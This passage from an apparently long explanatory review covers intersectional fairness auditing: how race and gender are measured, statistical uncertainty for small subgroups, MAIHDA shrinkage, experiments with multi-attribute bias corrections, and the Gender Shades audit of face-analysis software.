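| Observed race, after interaction | An impression that includes accent or surname | Discrimination in jobs and housing |
| Reflected race | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | Skin tone, hair, facial features | Discrimination, gaps in health care |

The wrong measure of race can hide part of a disparity. Suppose police stop 30% of the drivers who look Black to them and 10% of everyone else. Of 1,000 drivers, 100 look Black to the police, but 20 of these describe themselves in some other way. Another 20 drivers call themselves Black but do not look Black to the police. An auditor who uses the drivers' own descriptions will find that police stop 26% of Black drivers and about 10% of others, a gap of about 16 percentage points instead of 20.

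Skin tone can reveal differences within a racial category. Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, cite broad evidence that schools and the criminal justice system treat lighter-skinned Black people better than darker-skinned ones. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru sorted photographs by skin tone when they tested face-analysis software, partly because racial labels are unstable. Sorting by skin tone makes sense for software that analyzes only images, but Hanna and colleagues warn against equating skin tone with race. A lender who never sees applicants, for example, can still discriminate by race using surnames or addresses.

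Benthall and Haynes argue that a racial label records an event, in which someone placed a person in a category at a particular time and for a particular purpose, rather than a fact about the person like height. They recommend that datasets note who assigned each label, when and in what circumstances. Such notes would have answered the question about Broward County. They might also help settle whether people's recorded race changes with their social class. Penner and Saperstein reported that it does, but critics have attributed their result to measurement error.

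Benthall and Haynes also argue that a system that ignores race will reproduce racial inequality, while one that uses racial categories helps to entrench them. They propose that an algorithm use data on appearance, class and ancestry to find groups of people who live apart from one another, and that designers apply fairness checks to those groups instead. Hanna and colleagues reply that race affects people's lives whether or not a dataset includes it. Groups based on housing may mean little in a court or a school, and people would probably interpret them as races anyway. The proposal seems best suited to measuring segregation. An employer who discriminates responds to race as people ordinarily understand it, so an auditor needs the ordinary categories to detect the discrimination.

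Gender raises similar problems. A woman called Alex may seem to be a man to an employer who reads her CV and a woman to one who interviews her. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, argue that a measurement can be valid without being legitimate. Software that guesses gender from online photographs can validly measure how recruiters treat people who look like women, because recruiters react to what they see. Dong and Wang still consider every such guess illegitimate to some degree, since it overrides people's authority over their own gender. Self-reported gender is legitimate and works well for a study of pay, but less well for the study of recruiters. They would allow guessing only where it helps fight discrimination in a way no other reasonable method could.

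### Estimating race from names and addresses

Auditors often have to guess race as well, since many American lenders are not allowed to collect it. A common method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on a person's surname with data on where they live. Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 1,000 Black people and 1 in every 1,000 white people. The odds that the applicant is Black are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

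*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a system that keeps estimates of race as probabilities and never assigns anyone to a racial group. If a rejected applicant has a 0.75 probability of being Black and a 0.25 probability of being white, an auditor can count the rejection as 0.75 of a rejected Black applicant and 0.25 of a rejected white one. According to Dong and Wang, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used the method in 2013 to detect racial disparities in car loans.

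BISG is less useful for intersectional subgroups. It does not estimate gender, and a surname is probably a poorer clue to the race of a woman who took her husband's name. BISG will count a Black woman with a common English surname who lives in a mostly white area mostly as white. If lenders treat her differently from Black women in mostly Black areas, the audit will attribute much of that difference to the wrong group.

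### People the categories leave out

Some groups have no category of their own. American datasets have usually counted people of Middle Eastern and North African descent as white. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that many of them do not see themselves as white and that their experience differs from that of people with European ancestry. An auditor with such a dataset cannot tell whether a model works badly for them. Federal standards added a separate category in 2024, but older data lacks it.

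The same label can also refer to different groups in different countries. In Australia, "Black" can refer to Aboriginal people. Mickel imagines developers in the United States or South Africa receiving a dataset that uses the word in this sense without explanation. They could test a model's results for "Black" people without learning how it performs for the group they had in mind.

Researchers sometimes remove a group when they code their data. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) uses US mortgage data that records race and ethnicity in separate fields, so Black Hispanic applicants could be treated as their own group. The study instead codes all Hispanic applicants as Hispanic, "regardless of their race". This excludes Black Hispanic applicants from the Black group, and no later check on combinations of attributes can identify them.

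*An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) examined 60 papers from the first three years of a leading fairness conference. Few described how they defined racial categories, and even fewer justified their choices. Some used different notions of race within a single analysis.

Costanza-Chock (2018), in *Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination*, describes a harm to people for whom a system has no category. In June 2017 Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary and transgender, went through a body scanner at Detroit's airport. The scanner compared each traveller's body shape with a statistical norm, and the officer operating it had to select "male" or "female". Costanza-Chock expected an alarm either way, at the chest if the officer chose "male" and at the groin if "female". The scanner flagged the groin,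 and an officer then did a body search in front of other passengers.

Suppose the airport had recorded, for every scan, whether the officer selected male or female and whether the alarm went off. Of 1,000 travellers scanned as female, perhaps 5 are transgender or nonbinary and set off the alarm every time, while 10% of the other 995 set it off by chance. The alarm rate for all 1,000 is about 10.5%. If the rate for travellers scanned as male is 10%, comparing the two rates will show almost no difference. Checking combinations of gender and race will also miss the 5 travellers, because the gender column has only two values.

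A third value in the records would reveal the pattern, but it would also give a security agency a list of transgender travellers, which many of them would have good reason to fear. Better records also wouldn't stop the alarms, because the software would still compare every body with a male or a female norm. Costanza-Chock adds that white skin, American citizenship and a post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology protected against worse outcomes, such as detention or deportation. An audit of those outcomes would also need columns for race and citizenship.

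### How uncertain a small group's rate is

Adding categories makes the groups smaller. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Johannes Himmelreich and colleagues describe a European audit with three yes-or-no attributes (such as whether someone is white), a gender attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities. The number of subgroups is

2³ × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592.

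That is more than 11 yes-or-no attributes would produce (2¹¹ = 2,048). The European example leaves out age, and five age bands would raise the total to 12,960. An audit of 100,000 people would average 39 people per subgroup without age, or 8 with it. Real groups vary greatly in size, so many subgroups would be empty.

Suppose a model predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. It is right about 20 of 25 disabled Black women and 800 of 1,000 white men, an accuracy of 80% for both. If m is a group's accuracy in the sample and n is its size, a standard 90% confidence interval for its true accuracy is

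m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n).

Auditors can calculate a 90% confidence interval for a model's accuracy on each group. If they took many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 90% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. If a model is 80% accurate on samples of 25 women and 1,000 men, the standard error is 0.08 for the women and about 0.013 for the men. The interval runs from 67% to 93% for the women and from 78% to 82% for the men, so the model could easily be much worse for women than for men, or much better. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many people.

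Having many small groups also makes a fair model look unfair. Suppose each of the 2,592 subgroups has 25 people and the model's true accuracy is 80% for all of them. By chance alone, about ten subgroups will score 100% and about four will score 52% or lower. An auditor who divides the lowest score by the highest, as Ghosh and colleagues suggest, will get a ratio of about 0.5, although the true ratio is 1.

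The formula for the interval is unreliable for very small groups. If a model is right about all five members of a group, m(1 − m) is zero and the interval contains only 100%, even though a model with a true accuracy of 55% has about a 5% chance of getting all five right.

Ferrara uses a conventional significance test for large groups, where it works well, and Bayesian inference for small ones. Bayesian inference starts with a range of plausible rates and shifts it as data come in, so five correct predictions raise the estimate without making it certain. Ferrara also works out the smallest disparity that an auditor could detect in a group of a given size. Smaller disparities fall in a "no-power zone", where a finding of no unfairness means little. By the formula above, an audit of a group of 25 with an accuracy of about 80% would usually miss a true gap of less than 13 points.

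### Three tests for a fairness measure

Himmelreich and colleagues think some ways of handling small groups create new problems. They propose three tests that any measure of intersectional fairness should pass.

Minimal justice requires that a fairness measure not apply a lower standard to some groups, such as those with a history of discrimination. It requires equal weight for disadvantaged groups, not extra weight. The subgroup fairness measure of Kearns and colleagues fails this test because it weights disparities by group size. If one group is a tenth the size of another, the measure allows a disparity ten times as large for the smaller group. Disadvantaged groups are often underrepresented in data, so even a group that is large in the population may get this weaker protection.

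Consistent conceptualization requires a measure to apply one idea of fairness throughout. In their view, the relaxed definition of Molina and Loiseau fails because it requires equality but makes exceptions for a small number of people. The differential fairness of Foulds and colleagues meets the requirement because it allows no exceptions.

Incentive compatibility requires that a measure neither discourage people from collecting data nor reward predictions that the model's owner knows to be wrong. Himmelreich and colleagues use a hypothetical model to show how weighting by group size fails the first requirement. The model is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate for one group, a gap of 0.7. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If further data collection raises the group's share to 20%, the weighted gap becomes 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The model has not changed,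 but it would now fail any threshold between 0.007 and 0.14, which it would have passed before.

The preprint gives the second product as 0.014, but it should be 0.14. The correct figure makes the problem worse, because the weighted gap grows twentyfold rather than twofold. The example also keeps overall accuracy at 85%, but it would fall to about 72% if the badly served group made up a fifth of the data. Accounting for this lowers the weighted gap to 0.11, which does not affect the argument.

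They also tested the idea on real data by keeping progressively more of the data on small subgroups and retraining the model each time. In two of the four datasets they report in detail, the weighted gap rose for every small subgroup as its data grew, and in the other two it mostly rose. When they enlarged the whole dataset instead, so that each group's share stayed about the same, the weighted gap held steady or fell. This suggests that an auditor could remove the penalty for collecting more data on a small group by weighting groups by their share of the population instead of the dataset, although the lower standard for small groups would remain.

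The second part of incentive compatibility is more controversial. Himmelreich and colleagues object to statistical parity because a lender that knew exactly who would repay could still score better on it by deliberately making wrong predictions. Foulds and colleagues, who favour equal outcomes where injustice has shaped who can repay, would probably not be persuaded.

### From equal accuracy to enough accuracy

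Himmelreich and colleagues offer two measures of their own to illustrate how a measure could meet these tests. Both look for a level of accuracy, c, that the model reaches for every group, and both use the ends of the confidence intervals:

Optimist's c = the lowest value of m + 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n) in any group

Pessimist's c = the lowest value of m − 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n) in any group

The optimist presumes that a model is fair until the data show otherwise, while the pessimist presumes that it is unfair. For the lender with 25 disabled Black women and 1,000 white men, the optimist uses the upper end of the men's interval and concludes that the model may well be 82% accurate for both groups. The pessimist uses the lower end of the women's interval and would vouch only for 67% accuracy.

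A small group's results can have almost no effect on the optimist's measure. If the model is right about only two people in a group of four, the upper end of that group's interval is 91%, so the lender's score stays at 82%. With thousands of groups, chance can instead make the measure too low. In the example of 2,592 subgroups with a true accuracy of 80%, at least one subgroup would almost certainly have results poor enough to bring the optimist's measure below 70%. A standard correction widens the intervals to allow for the number of groups, but Himmelreich and colleagues leave it out of their main calculations.

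In principle, the optimist's measure can also discourage data collection, because more data narrows the interval and may expose a problem. To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers used 18 common fairness datasets, having dropped two others on which the models were always right. In each dataset, they found the subgroup that determined the score, kept 10% of its members, then 20% and so on up to 100%, and retrained the model each time. Both measures tended to rise as the data grew.

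This evidence is encouraging but weak. The models were tested on people whose data had helped train them, which inflates the accuracy figures, although the aim was to study the measures, not the models. Some of the subgroups that determined the results were also tiny. In one dataset, the pessimist's measure gave an impossible accuracy of −0.11 because it depended on a single Hawaiian girl.

In a widely used US census dataset, the subgroup with the lowest accuracy was white men in their fifties, at 80%. With 4,256 men in the subgroup, sampling error does not explain the result. By the pessimist's measure, the lowest-ranked subgroup was instead ten men in their sixties whose race was recorded as "other". Neither result shows which groups are disadvantaged, since a model can be less accurate for a privileged group because its members are harder to predict.

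Both measures replace equality with sufficiency, the idea that everyone should have enough, even if some have more. A lender could improve its score on many measures of equality by making its model worse for white men, but that would not improve its score on these two. However, they also allow large gaps between groups. If 80% accuracy is enough, a model whose true accuracy is 99% for white men and 81% for Black women counts as fair. Someone also has to decide how much accuracy is enough, which is not a statistical question.

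Accuracy may be a poor statistic to set a minimum for. If 90% of a group would default, a model that rejects the whole group is 90% accurate for it, even though it turns away everyone who would repay. Himmelreich and colleagues use accuracy only for simplicity and note that other statistics would work if higher values are better. For a lender, the true positive rate would be a more sensible choice.

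### Borrowing information from other groups

An auditor can also use data from all subgroups to estimate the result for each one. Health researchers do this with MAIHDA (multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy). "Discriminatory accuracy" here means how well people's subgroup predicts their outcome, not unfair treatment. Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024) explain the method in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*.

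MAIHDA models people at one level and their subgroups at another. For a yes-or-no outcome such as rejection for a loan, the basic model is

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + u,

where p is the probability of rejection in a subgroup, β₀ is the average level and u is the subgroup's departure from it. The model assumes that these departures follow a bell curve, and it uses all the subgroups together to estimate their variance, σ². The share of all variation that lies between subgroups is then

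σ²/(σ² + 3.29),

where 3.29 (π²/3) is the variance that this kind of model assigns to differences among people in the same subgroup. A share near zero means that knowing someone's subgroup says little about whether the lender will reject them.

The model pulls each subgroup's estimate towards the average, and pulls small subgroups harder. Statisticians call this shrinkage. In a simplified version that works directly with rates, the estimate keeps this fraction of a subgroup's distance from the average:

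variance between subgroups / (variance between subgroups + sampling variance).

Suppose the average rejection rate is 30% and the true rates of subgroups have a standard deviation of 5 points. If a lender rejects half of a subgroup of 25, the shrinkage estimate of that subgroup's rate is 35%, about 23% of the way from the average to the observed rate. For a subgroup of 1,000 with the same observed rate, the estimate is 48%, about 92% of the way.

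*Intersectionality and benefit receipt*, a study of who receives welfare benefits, favors shrinkage because it reduces false positives in small groups. Across many subgroups, the adjusted estimates will usually be closer to the truth than the raw rates. But if the lender treats one small group exceptionally badly, shrinkage will hide much of the harm. A small group must be treated worse than a large one before its estimate looks alarming, which is close to what minimal justice forbids.

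MAIHDA next adds the separate effects of gender, race and the other attributes to the model. Estimates for small subgroups then move towards what those effects predict, and u becomes the part they leave unexplained, which researchers treat as the interaction. The benefits study had 180 subgroups, from two genders, three age groups, 15 migration backgrounds and two levels of education. An ordinary regression with every interaction would need 180 coefficients, but a MAIHDA model needs only 19 coefficients and one variance.

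*Understanding intersectional inequality in access to primary care providers*, for example, found that 23.2% of the variation in whether people had a primary care provider lay between subgroups, with a 95% interval from 20.5% to 26.1%. Age accounted for 48.4% of the variation between subgroups, immigration status for 17.8%, income for 5.9%, race for 5.1% and gender for 5.0%. The study calls 23.2% a very good result for predicting individual outcomes, but more than three-quarters of the variation was still among people in the same subgroup. Gender by itself did little to explain which subgroups lacked a provider, though this does not show that gender is unimportant to health care.

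Humbert (2024), in *Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy*, tested whether the share of variation between subgroups depends on how finely people are divided. In a survey of more than 42,000 people about gender-based violence in European research organisations, the number of subgroups had no significant relationship with that share. This is reassuring, though it comes from one survey on one subject.

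Statisticians disagree about what the method reveals about intersectionality. *Understanding unequal ageing* reports that Lizotte and colleagues object to how researchers interpret the results as evidence of intersectional advantage or disadvantage, while Evans and colleagues consider these concerns unfounded.

One reason for care is that the remainder depends on what counts as the starting point. Take the earlier lender whose rejection rates showed an interaction of 10 points for Black women, with white men as the starting point. MAIHDA measures departures from a pattern that it fits to all the groups. If the groups are equal in size, and setting aside shrinkage and the logarithmic scale, the results are:

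| Group | Actual rejection rate | Predicted from separate effects | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 10% | 7.5% | +2.5 |
| White women | 20% | 22.5% | −2.5 |
| Black men | 30% | 32.5% | −2.5 |
| Black women | 50% | 47.5% | +2.5 |

The interaction still totals 10 points, but the model spreads it evenly over the four groups. A reader who looked only at the last column might conclude that white men suffer from their combination of race and gender as much as Black women do. The method is therefore safest when researchers report each subgroup's estimated rate alongside the remainder.

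### What better measurement can repair

Many of these faults have practical remedies. A lender with data on only 25 disabled Black women can collect data on more of them for its next audit and publish a confidence interval in the meantime. Hanna and colleagues recommend collecting more than one measure of race where possible, so that an auditor could compare how people describe themselves with how staff perceive them. Mickel designed a documentation sheet for developers to record why they chose their racial categories and how they assigned people to them.

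Sometimes a group has no more members to sample. If only 25 disabled Roma women in a region applied for a loan last year, the lender can count all of them and still not know how its model would treat the next 25. Shrinkage does not solve this, because it assumes that the group resembles others. Auditors then have to use other evidence, such as complaints, interviews and the rules that the system follows. Costanza-Chock, for example, drew on a single traveller's experience and showed what was wrong with the airport scanner by explaining how it worked.

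Measuring rates more precisely also cannot correct the records a model learns from. Hanna and colleagues cite a review of predictive policing in 13 American jurisdictions. In nine of them, the software used data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. The reviewers could identify this problem from the police departments' history, without comparing the software's results between groups.

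## Experiments on datasets: what happens when models are corrected for several attributes

Better records would give a lender more reliable rates for each subgroup, but the lender would still have to change its model if the rates were unequal. Researchers test such changes on public datasets. They train one model as usual and others with a fairness correction, then compare the results on people who were not in the training data.

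### Black women in the California census

In *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) looked at 26 widely cited papers that proposed fairness algorithms and found that only 7 reported results for more than one kind of attribute. Their own experiments used five datasets from Californian census records for 2018, with outcomes such as income, employment and travel time to work. They compared an ordinary neural network with five fairness methods, including the Learner and Auditor game of Kearns and colleagues. They measured unfairness as the largest gap in true positive rates between any two groups.

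Wang and colleagues first tested how the choice of groups affects the results. They trained each method on the same people, with Asian and Pacific Islander people labelled as one group, as two, or as more than ten, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Asian Indian. They always measured gaps among the ten or more smaller groups. Training on the most detailed labels often did not produce the smallest gaps. In the travel-time data, the Learner and Auditor game produced the smallest gap, 3 percentage points, using only two groups. Small groups may provide too little data to learn from, and some groups may be similar enough to share a label. The researchers therefore recommend choosing the training labels by experiment but always checking results on the most detailed groups available. They left out groups of fewer than 300 people, so the results don't show what works for the smallest communities.

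The category "other" raised the same problem. In the 2000 census, 97% of people who chose it for race also reported Hispanic origin, which suggests treating it as a separate group. Keeping it separate usually worked best for predicting employment. For income, two of the methods did better when the researchers moved each person in "other" into the racial group of the person whose data was most similar to theirs.

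They then tested whether a model could learn to make predictions for Black women from other people's data. They trained it on one subgroup at a time, using the same number of people from each, and tested it on Black women. The score was the chance that the model ranked a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, so guessing would score 50%. For income, the training group made little difference, with all scores between 75% and 77%. For travel time, the model scored 67% after training on Black women, 64% on Black men, 63% on white women and 59% on white men. Even the best mixture of Black men and white women did not match Black women's own data for travel time, although the results were noisy. For public health coverage, a mixture did about as well as Black women's own data.

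An auditor whose data include few Black women could therefore use data from related groups for some tasks but not others, and would have to run the experiment to find out which tasks.

Their last experiment concerned the order of the groups. In the income data they ranked four subgroups, defined by race and sex, from 1 (highest true positive rate) to 4 (lowest):

| Method | Largest gap (points) | Average rank of the subgroup with the fewest high earners | Average rank of the subgroup with the most |
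|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 13.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Reweighting | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Cost-sensitive training | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Differential fairness penalty | 4.7 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| Combination of models | 18.2 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Learner and Auditor game | 6.7 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The game halved the gap, but an average rank of 4.0 means that the subgroup with the fewest high earners still came last in every run. A gap of a few points may matter little at one employer, but the disadvantages add up if every employer's model puts the same people last. The largest gap also doesn't reflect the groups between the highest and the lowest, so true positive rates of 10%, 20% and 80% give the same gap as 10%, 60% and 80%. Ranks don't show how large a gap is, and a group can come last by only a tenth of a point, so an auditor needs both measures.

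Later researchers tested more methods and far more subgroups, and examined sampling noise more closely, but they still judged success mostly by the size of the gap between groups.

### What happens to the attribute left out

In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested whether correcting a model for one attribute makes it less fair on another. They used five datasets, each with two binary attributes that together define four subgroups. The attributes were sex and race in four datasets, and sex and age in the fifth, which covers credit card default. They applied 11 correction methods to four kinds of model, used three fairness measures and repeated each run 20 times.

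On average, correcting for one attribute widened the gap on the other in 57.5% of scenarios, though a method with no systematic effect would do so about half the time by chance. But the gap widened by a large and statistically significant amount in 29.1% of scenarios, and five of the 11 methods produced about nine-tenths of these cases. The worst method widened the gap in 88.3% of scenarios and the best in 22.5%.

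One of the five, reject option classification, changes only borderline decisions. It accepts borderline applicants from the disadvantaged group and rejects those from the advantaged one. Suppose a lender uses it to correct for gender. Chen and colleagues point out that the borderline applicants will often be white women and Black men, who each have one advantage and one disadvantage. With four subgroups of equal size, the result might be:

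| | Before | After correcting for gender |
|---|---|---|
| White men accepted | 60% | 60% |
| White women accepted | 50% | 60% |
| Black men accepted | 50% | 40% |
| Black women accepted | 40% | 40% |
| Gap between men and women | 10 points | 0 points |
| Gap between white and Black applicants | 10 points | 20 points |

The gender gap is gone, the racial gap has doubled, and Black women are no better off. Ferrara describes a related "debiasing paradox", in which helping one group further reduces the representation of an already underrepresented subgroup. For instance, correcting for gender may disadvantage men who care for relatives.

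Chen and colleagues suggest that the harm is smaller when people who are advantaged on one attribute also tend to be advantaged on the other, and they report a correlation of −0.64 in support. The evidence is thin because the two attributes were almost unrelated in all five datasets, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.10.

When given both attributes at once, the 11 methods narrowed the gap between subgroups in about 64% of scenarios on average. MAAT, which combines a model trained for accuracy with models trained for fairness on each attribute, was the most reliable, narrowing the gap in 98.3% of scenarios. Reweighting, which only changes how much each training example counts, narrowed it in 90%. Reject option classification did so in only 6.7%, so giving a method both attributes does not guarantee a narrower gap.

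Correcting for two attributes lowered accuracy by 2.4%, only slightly more than the 2.1% for correcting for one. The loss in F1-score, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right, roughly doubled from 0.8% to 1.7%. Much of this increase came from one method, Prejudice Remover. Without it, the average loss would have risen from about 0.6% to 0.9%.

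A crude way to shrink a gap between groups is to replace some of a model's predictions with the most common outcome, which makes the model equally bad for everyone. With two attributes, the 11 methods achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than this in only 52.4% of cases on average.

Chen later developed a method that needs no retraining, described in *Diversity Drives Fairness* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024). It copies each person's record with every combination of protected attributes, runs the model on all the copies and combines the outputs. For a non-white woman, it also runs the model on otherwise identical records for a white woman, a white man and a non-white man. Across 24 tasks, the method reduced unfairness between subgroups by 47.5% on average, which was 9.6 percentage points more than the best of seven other methods. Model performance fell by between 0.1%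 and 2.7%.

This method always gives the same answer for two applicants who differ only in race and sex. It therefore works much like deleting the race and sex columns, and any remaining gap must come through other features, such as occupation.

### From four subgroups to millions

*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* used the same Californian census data as Wang and colleagues, but with 4 to 12 protected attributes. Combining any number of these attributes gives between 1,229 and about 56 million subgroups. The program trains a model, finds the subgroup with the worst weighted gap in false positive rates, and adds a rule that limits the gap for that subgroup. It then retrains and searches again. It never needed more than 47 rules, because fixing the worst cases usually brought the others within the limit.

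The models lost a modest amount of accuracy. On new people, they usually exceeded the unfairness limit, but mostly by less than half of that limit. The optimizer consistently found worse-treated groups than Kearns and colleagues' Auditor, so a model that passes their audit may still be unfair by their own definition.

The figure of 56 million subgroups makes the method look better than it is. Each model was trained on 10,000 people, usually with a limit of 0.01 on the weighted gap, which gives no protection to subgroups of fewer than 100 people. Nearly all of the 56 million must have been smaller than that, and most must have been empty.

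*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) argues that, for these small subgroups, earlier training methods waste effort correcting gaps that are only sampling noise. Its method, SAFER, penalises only the part of a gap that noise cannot explain. For example, if a subgroup's gap is 10 points with a confidence interval from 3 to 17, SAFER penalises 3 points. If the interval for the same gap runs from −2 to 22, SAFER applies no penalty because the interval includes zero.

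The experiments covered five datasets with between 32 and 285 subgroups. The hardest test used Adult, a set of US census records in which models predict who earns more than $50,000. It had 228 subgroups and 4,522 people in the training data, or about 20 per subgroup, 5 of them high earners. The study compared versions of each method that at least halved the unexplained gaps, and scored their predictions by log loss, where lower is better. On Adult, SAFER scored 0.383 and the next-best method 0.411. SAFER also came first on the other four datasets, though its lead on German credit records was too small to mean much.

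The German records give the clearest evidence for ignoring noise, because almost no gaps could be confirmed from the data. With a strong fairness penalty, SAFER's log loss stayed at about 0.53. In a version that also penalised unconfirmed gaps, which may have been noise, log loss rose to 0.69, no better than predicting a 50% chance for everyone.

The drawback is that SAFER can leave real harm uncorrected, as the study acknowledges. In a subgroup with 5 high earners, sampling error alone can easily move the true positive rate by 40 percentage points, so a model could miss most high earners in such a subgroup and receive almost no correction. The comparison also favours SAFER somewhat, because the study evaluated all methods by the kind of gap SAFER was designed to reduce.

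In *MIFair*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) penalise mutual information, which measures how much a person's subgroup reveals about the model's results. It is zero when the results are independent of the subgroup, and it works for any number of subgroups. On the Adult dataset, they combined two values each of sex, race and relationship status (living in a family or not) into eight subgroups. With a strong enough penalty, every gap between two subgroups fell below 20 points, a range they describe as commonly acceptable.

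That standard is lenient, because a model could predict a high income for 25% of one subgroup and 5% of another and still pass. The gap is large given that only about 24% of the people in the Adult dataset earn more than $50,000. The method also worked less well for small non-white subgroups when it tried to equalise true positive rates. When it equalised overall accuracy instead, some gaps in true positive rates grew.

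In a separate comparison with 20 subgroups, an older method almost eliminated differences in predicted rates at 76% accuracy, while Monnier and colleagues kept 83% accuracy but removed less than half of the differences. The older method's result is less impressive than it looks, because a model that never predicted a high income would also be right about 76% of the time and have perfectly equal rates.

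### A harder test on hospital patients

Most of these experiments split one dataset at random, so the people in the test set closely resemble those in the training set. In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) set a more realistic task, predicting strokes within two years among 11,160 patients with an irregular heartbeat. They trained models on patients from six American states and tested them on later patients from five others. In the test states, 28% of the patients were Black, compared with 9% in training, and strokes were twice as common.

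Researchers tried 12 fairness methods on seven kinds of model and checked four subgroups: Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Only 22.3% of the runs with a single method narrowed the gap in error rates, and on average the gap grew by 7 points. Combining methods narrowed it in 26.2% of runs, but the average gap grew by 16 points. The same methods had generally helped on artificial data they had built to contain the bias each method was meant to fix.

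Some combinations did well, such as reweighting with balanced sampling, which cut one model's gap from 6.3 to 1.4 points with almost no loss of accuracy. But the best of many runs will look good partly by luck. The test included 679 Black patients. If strokes were as common among them as among the other patients, each of the two Black subgroups had about 50 stroke cases, and a 5-point change in the true positive rate would amount to two or three patients.

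This result comes from one clinical task, and the change of states may explain much of the failure. But lenders and hospitals regularly face such changes, so their success rates would probably be lower than those Chen and colleagues found on random splits.

### Convenient data and smaller gaps

The studies often use the same datasets. Chen and colleagues, *MIFair* and *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* all used Adult, and two of the other studies used the 2018 Californian census. Success on five datasets is therefore weaker evidence than it seems when other researchers have already tuned their methods on the same five.

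Researchers also took their attributes from whatever the datasets recorded. Monnier and colleagues tested their method on photographs of celebrities, with subgroups defined by sex and by "chubby", a label that came with the pictures and wasn't chosen on the basis of any theory of power. The outcomes can be just as arbitrary. Wang and colleagues treated a commute of more than 20 minutes as the desirable result, and admitted that this made sense only in a contrived case, such as a travel subsidy. Chen and colleagues listed defaulting on a credit card payment as the "favorable" outcome. These choices don't matter much for comparing algorithms, but they would matter a great deal if someone read the results as findings about fair treatment.

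Nearly all the studies count a smaller gap between groups as success, but a gap can shrink because the better-off group does worse. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested eight methods on 44 tasks and found that gains for disadvantaged groups coincided with losses for advantaged ones. It then applied the best method only to disadvantaged groups, which showed some promise of helping them without harming others. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls reaching equality by making better-off groups do worse "levelling down" and attributes its popularity to mathematical convenience.

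### Marginal correction, subgroup correction and causes

Chen and colleagues come closest to directly comparing marginal and subgroup correction. Their results give a lender good reason not to correct for gender alone, since this can easily widen the racial gap, and suggest that also correcting for race reduces accuracy only slightly. The results do not support training on every subgroup the data can define. Wang and colleagues sometimes got smaller gaps with coarser labels, and SAFER did better by ignoring unconfirmed gaps. A sensible lender would check the finest subgroups it can measure, try several corrections, and keep whichever works on applicants from a new year or region.

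These experiments cannot show why a gap exists. The researchers changed only the models, so if a correction makes a model predict high incomes for more Black women, the women's actual incomes stay the same. The correction and the measures it relies on work the same way whatever caused the gap.

Wang and colleagues found that models predict Black women's travel times best when trained on data from Black women, but they explicitly make no claims about social causes. The pattern could reflect segregated housing, the location of jobs or poor bus services. To choose between these explanations, a researcher would need to know where the women lived and worked, and could then compare their journeys before and after a new bus route opened.

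## Audits of deployed systems: what subgroup error rates and selection rates show

Researchers who correct a model on census records can inspect and retrain it, but auditors of a commercial system usually can't, because someone else owns it. Auditors instead feed in photographs, CVs or patient records and compare the outputs across groups. The best-known audit of this kind tested software that guessed people's sex from their faces.

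### Gender Shades

In spring 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ offered software that labelled faces as male or female. Their documentation gave no results on the standard tests. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested the three products on the same photographs and compared their errors across four subgroups.

"Gender Shades" first examined two image sets that other researchers used. In one, which the US government had designed to be geographically diverse, nearly 80% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were women with darker skin. Software could misclassify all of those women and still be more than 95% accurate on that set.

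Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and their populations were at opposite ends of the range of skin colour. The set contained 271 women and 318 men with darker skin, and 296 women and 385 men with lighter skin.

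Buolamwini and Gebru recorded skin type instead of race, partly because people considered Black in the United States have many different skin tones and racial categories vary between countries. Skin tone also had a plausible link to the software's errors, since default camera settings suit lighter skin. A dermatologist placed each person on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Three of the scale's six types describe people usually seen as white, so it is coarse for everyone else. Kong and others restate the results as error rates for Black women, a category that Buolamwini and Gebru did not record.

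These are the shares of each group that the software misclassified:

| | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% |

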